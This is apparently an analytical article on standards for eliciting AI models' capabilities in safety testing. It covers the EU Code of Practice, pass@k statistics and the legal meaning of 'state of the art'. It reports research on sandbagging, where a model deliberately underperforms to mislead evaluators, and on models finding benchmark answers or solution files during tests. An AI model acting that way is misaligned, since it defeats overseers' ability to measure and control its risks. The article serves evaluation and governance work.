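# Standards for adequate capability elicitation in AI governance, and outside critiques of developer practice

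## What capability elicitation is and what "adequate" could mean

Capability elicitation means drawing out what a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Developers, government institutes and independent testing organisations do this before a model is released, often to find out whether it could help someone break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. If they test too weakly, the result understates the model's ability. Researchers call this under-elicitation, and they call the difference between the recorded score and the score that better elicitation would have reached the elicitation gap. Laws, codes and company policies now call for elicitation good enough to rely on, but people disagree about what "good enough" means.

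Definitions of capability elicitation differ slightly. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wants models evaluated "at the upper limit of their abilities". *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, asks evaluators to elicit capabilities only to the level their question requires, which may be below the upper limit. The network's members are nine countries, including the UK, and the European Union. The EU's code of practice for AI developers has its own definition.

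### Why one model gets different scores

In September 2026 ARC Prize, a foundation that runs AI benchmarks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. Its best score was 62.7% when the software connecting it to the games carried forward only the notes the model saved. Its best score rose to 99.9% when the software also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the first set-up, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending only on how much the model reasoned.

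OpenAI had described the mechanism two months earlier, for an older model. The official software discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that changing both settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's own later runs support the same conclusion. ARC Prize still publishes the lower kind of score because it shows how models from different companies compare under one minimal interface.

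Evaluators have a fairly standard set of things they can change:

- They can reword the prompt, which is the text the model receives, add solved examples to it, or ask the model to plan before it acts.
- They can give the model tools, such as a command line, a Python interpreter or a web browser.
- They can put the model inside a scaffold, software that lets it plan, use tools and act over many steps. The scaffold usually also caps how many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) the model may use before the run stops.
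- They can let the model try the same task repeatedly and count any success, or pick the best answer.
- They can fine-tune the model, meaning that they train it a little further, for instance on tasks like those in the test.
- They can test a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones. Otherwise the test may record refusals, and a model that refuses to explain a poison may know perfectly well how to make it.

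The gain from any of these depends heavily on the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 with far larger token budgets than usual. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics, raising the budget from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added about 12 percentage points on average, though the gain varied widely between models and the sample had only twelve problems. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, a much larger increase added about a third of a point. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, repeated submissions raised scores by 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when it was not.

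### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on any single attempt. If attempts are independent, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 10% and k = 10, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. So a model that fails a task nine times in ten will probably solve it at least once for someone who can try ten times. Across a benchmark, pass@k is the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) recounts that Chen and colleagues introduced the metric in their paper on Codex, an early code-writing model. They also gave a steadier way to estimate it than making only k attempts, which is to make a larger number of attempts n, count the c successes, and compute the chance that a random selection of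 k of those attempts contains at least one success.

The formula does not hold when a shared factor makes attempts succeed or fail together. *UpSkill* (2026) gives the example of identical prompts run with little randomness in the model's output, where the tenth attempt may nearly duplicate the first. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) adds shared prompt templates, leftover cached state and task difficulty.

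Unequal difficulty is the easiest of these to overlook, because the problem arises whenever someone puts a benchmark average into the formula. If a model solves one task 20% of the time and never solves another, the average is 10%, and the formula predicts 65% for ten attempts. The actual rates are about 89% for the first task and zero for the second, which average roughly 45%. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the formula gives an upper bound when attempts are correlated or tasks differ in difficulty. In the logs they examined, attempts at the same problem were close to independent, so nearly all of the shortfall came from differences in difficulty.

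Bay and Yearick also distinguish producing a right answer from recognising it. Someone attacking a computer system can see whether an exploit works, so one success in ten attempts is enough. Someone with ten candidate recipes for a toxin and no laboratory has to guess which one to trust. If they choose the answer the model gives most often, more attempts can make them more confident in a wrong one. Disputes about developers' reports often concern whether pass@k or a single-attempt score is the fairer measure of danger, and the answer depends partly on whether the user can check the output.

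### The "five to twenty times" estimate

AISI's protocol page repeats the claim that elicitation techniques can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, the total computation used to train it. The figure almost certainly comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They needed a common unit for techniques that researchers had measured on different benchmarks, so they defined the compute-equivalent gain. To calculate it, they add a technique to a model trained with compute C and record the new score, then estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach that score. The gain is C′/C.

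In one of their cases, a model writes 100 solutions to a mathematical word problem and a second, fine-tuned model picks the most promising. A model with 6 billion parameters using this method outperformed one with 175 billion parameters without it. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the method's gain was equivalent to at least a 26-fold increase in training compute.

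The original wording is looser than the range AISI quotes. Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they surveyed were worth more than 5x and some more than 20x, so 20x was not an upper limit. They ran no experiments of their own, had little confidence in any single estimate, and warned that a gain often held only in one domain, as when a calculator helps with arithmetic but little else.

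The figure is also dated. The survey covers models of the GPT-3 and GPT-4 generations, and one of the techniques it assessed, asking a model to think step by step, has since become part of training. OpenAI describes its current models as trained to reason privately before they answer. The paper remains good evidence that cheap work after training can improve performance a great deal, but it doesn't provide a correction factor for 2026 test scores.

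### Why low scores need more support than high ones

A model that breaks into a test system has shown that it can break into that system, even if the evaluator's prompts were clumsy and the token budget was small. If the model fails, there are at least two explanations, and the score alone cannot separate them: the model lacks the ability, or the test did not bring it out. Under-elicitation therefore does the most harm to a rule-out claim, a developer's claim that test results show a model lacks a dangerous capability. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues more generally that a published capability claim without a description of the elicitation behind it is really a claim about a testing configuration.

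High scores can also be misleading. NAAIMES lists cases in which models searched for benchmark answers online or found solution files left in the test environment, and a model may also have seen the questions in training. The asymmetry holds only once an evaluator has ruled these out. But these are specific faults that an evaluator can look for in the transcripts, whereas there is no complete list of things that might have raised a low score.

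A model can fail a task many times in a row and still be capable of it. A model with a true success rate of 10% fails ten independent attempts in a row about 35% of the time. At a true rate of 1%, it fails thirty in a row about 74% of the time. The standard estimator of pass@k returns zero in both cases, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cautions that a zero estimate does not mean a zero probability. The same paper notes that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what the model could do after further training, so even a very long run of failures does not show what fine-tuning would produce.

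Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, makes it even harder to establish what a model can do. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that behavioural tests can set a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper bound unless the model cooperates, because a capable model can reproduce exactly the behaviour of one that lacks the ability. This argument concerns what is possible and does not show that any particular model behaves this way. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) stated that the tests then available could not rule out a given harmful capability.

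### Three readings of "adequate"

If no test can fully rule out a capability, a standard has to require something weaker, and "adequate elicitation" has at least three plausible meanings.

One meaning of "adequate" is that the evaluator made enough effort and followed a sound procedure. The evaluator tries a reasonable range of techniques, fixes obvious faults, keeps the tasks used for tuning separate from those used for the final score, and documents everything. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, designed its early guidelines to require an amount of work that a small, experienced team could hopefully complete within a month. An auditor can check this kind of adequacy from records. But a team can do all this and still miss the capability, and METR acknowledged that its method could err in either direction.

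Another standard is parity with a realistic attacker, meaning that testers should try at least as hard as the attacker would. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses this as a grading criterion, and gave one company's policy half marks because it listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use without connecting them to what any threat actor would do. Parity ties the test to the harm, which seems right for misuse. But someone has to specify the attacker, and AISI notes that attackers vary widely in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources. The answer also goes out of date as tokens get cheaper and new techniques appear after release. Davidson and colleagues suggested a safety buffer for this reason, with protections starting below the level of capability considered dangerous.

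On the most demanding reading, elicitation is adequate when it comes close to the model's true ceiling, the best performance anyone could get out of it. Meeting this standard would be enough to support a rule-out claim, but nobody can observe the ceiling directly. The nearest practical sign is a score that stops rising as the evaluator uses more tokens, though a plateau may only mean that this particular scaffold can't make good use of the extra tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* treats a score that is still rising when the test stops as a lower bound.

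AISI's cyber tests show how the readings differ. The institute and the security company Irregular gave recent models up to 50 million tokens per attempt on hacking exercises. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of the tasks were solved only between 10 and 50 million tokens, and that a run at the full limit cost around $10 on average and never more than $60.

An evaluator might cap every attempt at 10 million tokens, tune prompts on separate tasks, read the transcripts and document each choice. This procedure is careful, but it fails attacker parity, because anyone with $60 and a comparable scaffold could exceed the cap and solve tasks that the report lists as unsolved. Raising the cap to 50 million would restore parity with that attacker but would not reach the ceiling. McFadyen and colleagues report that all ten models tested on AISI's short hacking exercises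 were still improving at 50 million tokens, and AISI has since seen the latest models score higher at 100 million and beyond.

The gap is large enough to change a risk assessment. AISI measured its published trend in cyber ability with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. Raising that budget to 50 million increased the length of tasks one recent model could complete with 80% reliability from about 40 minutes of human working time to about 4 hours.

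An evaluation can also match the attacker's resources but use an unsound procedure. Suppose a second evaluator allows 50 million tokens, as many as the attacker uses, but refines the prompts on the same exercises that produce the final score. That score may overstate what the model would do against an unfamiliar system.

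## What the EU Code of Practice requires

Article 55(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable AI models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", carry out adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate risks that could spread across the EU. The article doesn't mention elicitation. The elicitation standard is in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice for providers (the Code), published on 10 July 2025.

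The duty covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. This class currently includes models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), according to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

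### A voluntary way to comply

Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says signatories will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance another way. Companies that don't sign must still comply, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) says they must demonstrate compliance through other means. CSET expects regulators to treat the Code as a guide to how thorough those means should be.

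CSET says signing brings a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a provider who follows the Code complies with the Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) is more cautious, stating that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company could therefore, in principle, follow every measure and still breach Article 55.

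In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers elicitation. Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, was still not on the list, and neither were the large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The count of 21 overstates how many companies have taken on elicitation duties, because providers with no systemic-risk model may also sign the chapter.

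The Commission publishes the official text as a PDF on the page that lists the signatories. The text exists only in English, as the Future of Life Institute notes on its web version.

### The elicitation clause

Measure 3.2 of the Code commits signatories to "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations of each systemic risk. They must choose methods that suit the model and the risk, and include some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Appendix 3 gives the details, and Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation.

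Signatories have a general duty under the Code to elicit the model to at least a state-of-the-art level, using techniques that are themselves at least state of the art. Since the glossary places the state of the art beyond accepted best practice, copying what most competitors do would not be enough.

The Code defines model elicitation as technical work that systematically enhances what a model can do, so that evaluators can measure the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained". This comes close to requiring evaluators to find the most the model can do. The word "likely" weakens the standard a little, because it seems to exclude results that someone might reach only by luck or at enormous expense. The definition also covers propensities (what a model tends to do), affordances and effects.

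Appendix 3.2 requires elicitation techniques that minimise the risk of under-elicitation, but it has no rule for when to stop. If the requirement is taken literally, an evaluator whose scores are still rising at 50 million tokens has not minimised the risk and should continue. The principle of proportionality probably limits this requirement, since under the Code's recitals, the introductory principles that guide its interpretation, the depth of scrutiny should match the size of the risk. The provider must still judge when further elicitation is no longer worthwhile.

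Providers also have to minimise the risk that the model deceives its evaluators, for instance by sandbagging. The appendix lists steps a provider might take, such as fine-tuning the model, improving the prompts, and adjusting test-time compute (the computation a model uses while working on an answer), rate limits, scaffolding and tools. These are only examples, so omitting one is not automatically a breach. Most of them address clumsy testing and would do little about a model that fails on purpose. Fine-tuning is the most likely exception, since further training may bring out an ability that the model was withholding. The glossary's examples of sound evaluation are more relevant to deliberate failure. They include close inspection of the model's actions, reasoning traces that evaluators can read, and techniques that measure or reduce a model's ability to evade oversight.

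Appendix 3.2 then sets two minimum requirements:

- The evaluators must match the elicitation ability of the misuse actors in the provider's own risk scenarios.
- They must match the context in which people will use the model, for example by giving it an equivalent scaffold or the same tools. This covers products that the provider plans or is merely considering. It also covers products already built on similar models, provided that the provider knows of them and cannot exclude a similar use of its own model.

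Matching the attacker's level is necessary but not sufficient, even when the relevant attacker is an amateur with a chatbot subscription, whom a provider can match with very little work. The appendix introduces both requirements with the words "at least", and the general duty applies on top of them. For some risks, there may be no attacker to match. The Code requires every signatory to assess loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model, and the danger may come from the model itself. The evaluator can then rely only on the general duty and the expected use context.

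Other parts of the Code narrow the knowledge condition on similar products, which might otherwise seem to reward providers for not looking. Measure 3.1 requires providers to gather information that does not depend on their own model, and it suggests market analysis of other companies' models as one method. A provider that overlooked a well-known agent product would have trouble claiming not to have known about it.

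### Access, time and engineering

A duty to elicit a model's capabilities well has little effect if testers have only two days and the model refuses every request. Appendix 3.4 sets out what the testing teams need.

Evaluation teams need adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safety mitigations. The Code's example is a helpful-only model, "if it exists". A company that never trained one is therefore not in obvious breach of this clause, but if refusals lowered its scores, it would still have to explain how its elicitation was state of the art. Where appropriate, teams should also have access to the model's chains of thought (its written-out reasoning) and its internals, such as the raw probabilities from which it picks each word. They should also receive relevant information, such as the system prompt, test sets and earlier evaluation results.

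Providers must allow enough time to design or adapt the tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. That is about the same as the month of work for which METR designed its early guidelines. Because the figure is an example, a shorter period is not automatically a breach, but a provider that allowed five days for a new kind of test would need to explain why.

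The compute budget must allow for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. Teams also need enough engineering support to inspect the results and fix whatever artificially lowered them, and the Code lists software bugs and refusals as causes. This support matters in practice because somebody has to read the transcripts to tell whether the model lacked an ability or a tool crashed.

The Code also gives examples of suitable qualifications for evaluators: a PhD or equivalent research experience, three years of work in a relevant field, or having developed a widely used evaluation for the risk in question. The team as a whole must combine technical skill with knowledge of the subject. A team of machine-learning engineers without a biologist would struggle to meet this requirement when evaluating biological weapons risks.

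Appendix 3.1 adds a general requirement that evaluations be scientifically rigorous, with internal validity (the result is accurate for the test setting), external validity (the result is a reasonable proxy for behaviour elsewhere) and reproducibility. The glossary's suggestions for showing internal validity include large enough samples and repeated runs under different conditions, with prompts of different strength, but it gives no numbers for sample size or repeated runs.

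### The safety margin

Under Measure 4.1, a provider defines risk tiers, which are measurable levels of model capability, and uses them to decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. That decision must include a safety margin for several uncertainties, and the Code explicitly lists under-elicitation among them. Others include improvements in capability after the assessment, the track record of similar assessments, and safeguards that users might get around.

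The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" and leaves its size to the provider. In AISI's cyber tests, a larger token budget took one model from 40-minute tasks to 4-hour ones, which suggests how large the margin might need to be. Suppose a provider had set the boundary of a dangerous tier at 4 hours and, to be careful, treated 2 hours as the limit. At the smaller budget, the model would have scored 40 minutes, well below the limit, even though it was capable of 4-hour tasks. The provider would have needed a sixfold margin to detect that the model was at the boundary.

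A sixfold margin would be more of a burden for providers than proper elicitation, and it would flag many models that are far from the tier, so providers have a reason to prefer better tests. But this incentive works only if someone checks that the margin reflects how weak the tests are. Otherwise, a company could combine light elicitation with a small margin and describe both as appropriate.

### External evaluators

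Appendix 3.5 requires qualified outside evaluators to test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the provider's internal testing. They must be independent of the provider in their finances, operations and management, and free to reach their own conclusions. They must also have expertise in the risk, experience with model evaluations and proper information security, and must agree to protect commercial secrets if they need access to them.

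External evaluators must meet the same Appendix 3 standard as the internal team, including its rules on elicitation. The provider must give them the same adequate access, information, time and resources, and may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of their tests without permission. This restriction protects the evaluators from interference and also protects the test itself, because a provider that saw the questions could train on them.

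### Lighter tests and exemptions

Between full assessments, signatories may run lighter tests, such as automated benchmarks, that don't have to follow the full standard in Appendix 3. Signatories choose when to run these tests, for example after a certain amount of training compute or before giving more people access. They must complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market. A model still in development or internal use may have had only the lighter tests, unless the results made further assessment necessary.

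After release, a provider must repeat the full assessment when it has reasonable grounds to believe its original case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code's examples of such grounds include further training, new tools, more inference compute and a material improvement in evaluation methods. An elicitation technique invented after release can therefore make a new assessment necessary. For its most capable models, a provider must also update the assessment at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities and other relevant properties haven't changed, a more capable model will replace it within a month, or the model being assessed qualifies as "similarly safe or safer".

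That last category, in Appendix 2, is the most important exemption. A provider may treat a model as similarly safe or safer for a particular risk if it meets three conditions in comparison with a reference model:

- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
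- There are no known differences between the models, and no other reasonable grounds, that point to a material increase in risk.

The exemption removes the duties to bring in external evaluators before release and to give them free access afterwards. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the exemption also removes the six-monthly updates. No clause expressly waives Appendix 3.2 for the company's own tests, although Appendix 2 refers loosely to "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the assessment.

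The comparison with a reference model is vulnerable to under-elicitation for two reasons. First, a weak test makes a new model look less capable, which helps it qualify. If the test software discards the model's reasoning after every step, as it did in OpenAI's puzzle-game example, a stronger model could easily score no higher than the reference. Second, the elicitation rules may not apply in full, because the opening line of Appendix 3 limits the appendix to evaluations within a full assessment. The Code does, however, require providers to run the comparison benchmarks in line with Measure 3.2 and to allow a wide margin for measurement errors.

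The reference model may also have been poorly tested. Any model on the market before 10 July 2025 can serve as a reference, even if it was never evaluated to the Code's standard, as long as the provider knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. This rule probably won't help a company with a new flagship, which would normally outscore any model from mid-2025, but it could help with smaller and cheaper models.

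A provider may also go without external evaluators if it looks for qualified ones but fails to appoint any. It must start looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If it proceeds without one, it must count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Under a more general exception in the recitals, signatories will often need state-of-the-art methods "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" with simpler ones. This is sensible for a model that can't perform the most basic steps of an attack. But for a model near the frontier, it is hard to see how a simple test could be conclusive, because a low score proves little.

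### Testing for cyber offence

The Code settles some of a provider's choices about testing and leaves others open, for example when the provider is about to release a strong coding model and has to test whether it could help someone carry out cyber attacks.

| Choice | What the Code settles | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to test | Every signatory must assess cyber offence | The number and detail of the attack scenarios |
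| Misuse actor | The test must at least match the actors relevant to the scenarios | Who those actors are |
| Budget | It must be adequate and allow long runs, parallel runs and repeats | Tokens per attempt, number of attempts, when to stop |
| Scaffold | It must at least match planned products and known uses of similar models | How much work to put into a scaffold built for attacks |
| Refusals | Testers need adequate access to the version with the fewest safeguards | Whether to train a helpful-only model if none exists |
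| Scoring | The method must be scientifically rigorous | Whether one success in many attempts counts as a pass |

The scaffold is the easiest of these. If the provider intends to sell the model as a coding agent with a command line and a web browser, the testers must give the model equivalent tools. If security researchers already run similar models in a well-known hacking scaffold, the testers must match that scaffold too, unless the provider can rule out such use of its own model. A provider would rarely be able to rule this out for a model that anyone can reach through an API.

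The choice of misuse actor matters more, and the provider makes it when writing the scenarios. In its rules on protecting a model from theft, the Code defines "non-state external threats" as operations by the equivalent of about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on a single operation and already have major attack infrastructure. Appendix 3.2 does not require providers to use this definition for elicitation.

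This choice can greatly change the estimated chance of a successful attack. Suppose the model breaks into a certain target once in every thousand attempts, and attempts are independent. At $60 a run, the highest cost AISI recorded, a lone attacker with $600 can afford ten attempts, which gives about a 1% chance of at least one success. If the ten professionals spent a tenth of their budget, roughly $100,000 when a euro is worth a dollar, they could afford about 1,670 attempts, which gives about an 81% chance.

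A provider that chose the lone attacker and a provider that chose the professionals could both claim to have matched the relevant misuse actor, but the first would have a cheaper test and a more reassuring result. Letting providers choose the actor for tests of their own products is probably the largest gap in the standard.

The provider's discretion has limits. The Code's description of cyber offence covers both lowering the barriers for malicious actors and increasing the harm they could do. The first suggests an attacker with little skill and the second an expert, so a scenario about amateurs would cover only half of the risk. Scenarios must be "appropriate", and signatories have agreed to interpret every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. The provider also has to describe its elicitation to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises the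 provider. If the AI Office disagreed with the choice of attacker, it could make good arguments from the Code, but the Code gives no number it could cite.

### How the wording changed

Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the three drafts that preceded the final text to 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. The elicitation standard changed substantially in the eight months between the first draft and the final text.

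The European Commission's first draft would have committed signatories to a "best-in-class" level of capability elicitation to "fully elicit the capabilities of a model". It also called for testing the model in two settings, one typical of its future use and one that revealed its maximum potential to cause systemic risk. With almost no qualification, the draft treated elicitation as adequate only if it found the model's maximum capabilities. It listed engineering budgets among the means of doing so but set no amount.

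The second draft attached key performance indicators to many of its measures. The indicator for elicitation was based on the number of engineering hours a provider spent. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed it, and the drafters' notes explain that counting hours seemed wrong for the size and organisation of many providers and "would not be sufficient either". The drafters also removed indicators from several neighbouring measures, mostly because companies could satisfy the metric without achieving its purpose.

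Both reasons are fair, since a team can spend 500 hours on poor prompts and a small company with good tools may need only 50. But the engineering-hours indicator was the only part of the elicitation standard that an outsider could have checked by counting, and the final text has no replacement for it.

The third draft also narrowed the duty by requiring only elicitation that was "appropriate and proportionate" to the risk. In their notes, the drafters stressed that some attackers would be unable to elicit a model's full capabilities. This answered a natural objection from industry that companies shouldn't have to test for abilities no realistic attacker could bring out. The notes don't record which companies or groups raised the point. The drafters had received 336 submissions on the second draft and held workshops for providers.

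The draft's compromise wording still required a provider to elicit the upper limit of the model's current and reasonably foreseeable capabilities. In the same sentence, the draft required elicitation to match the realistic ability of potential attackers, noting that some of them might not reach that limit. These requirements lead to different tests for a model whose likely attackers are unskilled, and the draft didn't say which should take precedence.

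The final version resolves most of this. It drops the "upper limit" and the remark about weak attackers. Matching the attacker is now a minimum, under a general duty that is "at least" state of the art. The elicitation clause no longer includes the words "appropriate and proportionate", although proportionality remains a principle in the recitals. The safety margin now accounts for foreseeable improvements in capability. Overall, the final clause requires less than the first draft did, since providers do not have to elicit a model fully, but it makes it harder than the third draft did to defend a weak test by pointing to a weak attacker.

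The final text also differs from the European Commission's third draft in less visible ways. In the third draft, 20 business days "could" indicate that testers had enough time, while the final text calls such a period appropriate for most cases. The final text also omits the third draft's link between the time needed and how closely the tested version resembled the one the company would release. The third draft called for best efforts to express safety margins quantitatively where possible, but Measure 4.1 of the final text has no such clause.

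The exemption for similar models grew between the third draft and the final text. In the third draft, it covered only models that a company had derived directly from a safe one, for instance by fine-tuning it or compressing it into a smaller model. The drafters warned in their notes that an overly broad definition could open "a big loop-hole", and invited critical feedback. In the final text, the model no longer has to be derived from the one it is compared with. A provider may use any reference model it knows well enough, including another company's if the provider has that model's parameters and all the other information a full assessment would need.

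## What "state of the art" and "best efforts" mean in law

Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires providers to elicit a model's capabilities to at least a state-of-the-art level, so an argument about weak testing will probably depend on what "state of the art" means. The AI Act uses the phrase in Article 55 without defining it. The duty has applied only since August 2025 and has no settled case law. The remaining sources for interpreting the phrase are the Code's glossary and older areas of law where courts have interpreted similar words.

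### Three terms in the glossary

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept at a given time as the best for assessing and reducing systemic risk. It defines "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". An "appropriate" measure is one that is suitable and necessary for its purpose, and it may be best practice, state of the art or something more innovative than either.

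The regulated companies therefore set best practice themselves, and there are few of them. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) reports that the Code's drafters expected the safety chapter to cover 5 to 15 providers at any time. If all of them accepted a cap of 10 million tokens per attempt as the best way to test, the cap would be best practice by definition. But it would fall short of the state of the art if researchers elsewhere had shown that larger budgets reveal more capabilities.

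The safety margin in Measure 4.1 of the Code has to be "appropriate", so a provider might meet that requirement with a margin its competitors also use. But it couldn't defend its elicitation by showing that it matches competitors' practice, because elicitation has to be "at least" state of the art.

The glossary applies to companies that signed the Code. A company that didn't sign must still comply with Article 55, but it could argue that "state of the art" has a less demanding meaning there. The Act's wording supports both sides. Article 8, which covers high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring, refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Article 55 omits "generally acknowledged", which suggests that a method can count before most of the field accepts it. But Article 55 also refers to "standardised protocols and tools", which supports the less demanding reading because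 new techniques take time to standardise.

Soder and Prović, of interface, a European think tank, argue that legislators kept the Act broad so that it wouldn't go out of date. The Code supplied the detail because formal European standards would have taken years. In their view, the Code shows how the Commission is likely to interpret the Act, which would make the glossary relevant even to companies that didn't sign the Code. But they point out that the Code requires state-of-the-art safeguards without specifying which ones. The Code's elicitation clause has a similar problem, since it lists techniques only as examples.

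### Can a weak test rule out a risk?

Under Recital (a) of the Code, a provider may use a less advanced method if it can "conclusively" rule out the systemic risk. This looks circular, because the provider would be relying on a low score from a weak test.

Suppose a provider gives a model a set of biology questions with a plain prompt, and the model does badly. The provider concludes that the model poses no biological risk and skips testing it with tools or fine-tuning. That conclusion holds only if tools and fine-tuning would not have helped much, which the skipped tests would have checked.

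Providers can get around this, but they need more than a low score on a weak test. They could compare the model with a stronger one. If a provider has thoroughly elicited a large model's capabilities and found it far from dangerous, a small model trained to imitate it is probably no more dangerous. Evaluators could also make a simple test very generous by giving the model a correct plan, working tools and a hint at every step, which is more help than any realistic attacker would have. If the model still can't do the elementary steps, that is fairly strong evidence that it lacks the capability, although it might be sandbagging or might succeed after fine-tuning.

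Both methods work best for models well behind the frontier, so the exception should rarely help a provider's flagship.

Recital (c) raises the same difficulty. It makes the depth of scrutiny proportionate to the risk, but a provider learns how large the risk is through scrutiny. Recital (g) invokes the precautionary principle, particularly where poor data prevent a complete assessment, so it weighs against treating missing evidence as reassurance. Recital (f) offers a better route for a provider that wants to save money. A more efficient method should count as advancing the state of the art if the provider can demonstrate that it gives equal or better safety outcomes. For elicitation, the provider would presumably have to compare the cheaper and more expensive methods on at least some models.

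A recital also probably cannot override Appendix 3.2, which contains no such exception. The Court of Justice settled this for EU legislation in *Nilsson* (1998), holding that a preamble is not binding and cannot justify departing from the operative provisions. The Code isn't legislation, but a court or regulator might well treat its recitals the same way.

### The three German levels

The best-known legal analysis of "state of the art" comes from a dispute over a nuclear reactor. In 1972 German authorities granted a first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, and a farmer who owned land within a mile of it sued. The Atomic Energy Act required every necessary precaution in light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. A lower court doubted that parliament could leave the requirement so open-ended and referred the question to the constitutional court.

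In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Federal Constitutional Court upheld the law and distinguished three levels of technical standard that a legislature can choose from. These levels are roughly analogous to the terms in the Code's glossary, and the elicitation examples are only illustrations.

| German level | What the authority looks for | Nearest term in the Code | Possible example in elicitation |
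|---|---|---|---|
| Generally recognised technical rules | The majority opinion among practitioners | Best practice | Several attempts per task with common tools |
| State of the art | Advanced methods, even without general recognition | State of the art | A new scaffold that works on several models but that few developers use |
| Existing scientific knowledge | The latest scientific findings | More innovative methods, beyond the state of the art | An experimental way to detect sandbagging, tried only on toy models |

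The court noted a trade-off between the first two levels. An authority can fairly easily find out what most practitioners think, but majority opinion lags behind technology. A state-of-the-art standard avoids this lag but makes the facts harder for courts and agencies to establish.

The ruling doesn't bind EU institutions, but Schmitz argues in *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of ‘State of the Art’* that its three levels also work for EU law because they don't depend on a particular technology. She says a security measure begins as scientific knowledge, usually becomes state of the art when it is mature enough to reach the market, and becomes a generally accepted rule as its use spreads. Scientific knowledge is the highest level and includes findings that nobody can yet put into practice.

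Elicitation techniques don't have much of a market, so the nearest equivalent to being on the market is probably that other people can run the technique, because its inventors have released the code or described it in enough detail. On that reading, a scaffold could become state of the art within weeks of its release, but a theoretical proposal would not qualify until somebody made it work. However, the Code's phrase "forefront of relevant research" could also fit the highest German level, and a regulator that read it that way would expect providers to try techniques that are still experimental.

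The constitutional court also found open wording acceptable because rigid safety rules, even if anyone could write them, would hold back both technical progress and protection. It accepted some legal uncertainty as a result and left authorities and courts to specify what the words require. The Code's drafters dropped their engineering-hours indicator for similar reasons.

The comparison has an important limit. In Germany, a licensing authority examined the reactor before anyone could build it, whereas under the AI Act the provider itself decides what the state of the art requires and releases the model without a licence.

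*Kalkar* also helps interpret "conclusively" in recital (a). The German law allowed a licence even when nobody could exclude future damage with absolute certainty. The probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and the worse the consequences, the lower it had to be. If "conclusively" meant absolute certainty, no test would satisfy it. A standard like the German one would make the exception usable, but a provider would need much stronger evidence to rule out help causing a pandemic than help taking down a website.

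### Data protection and cybersecurity

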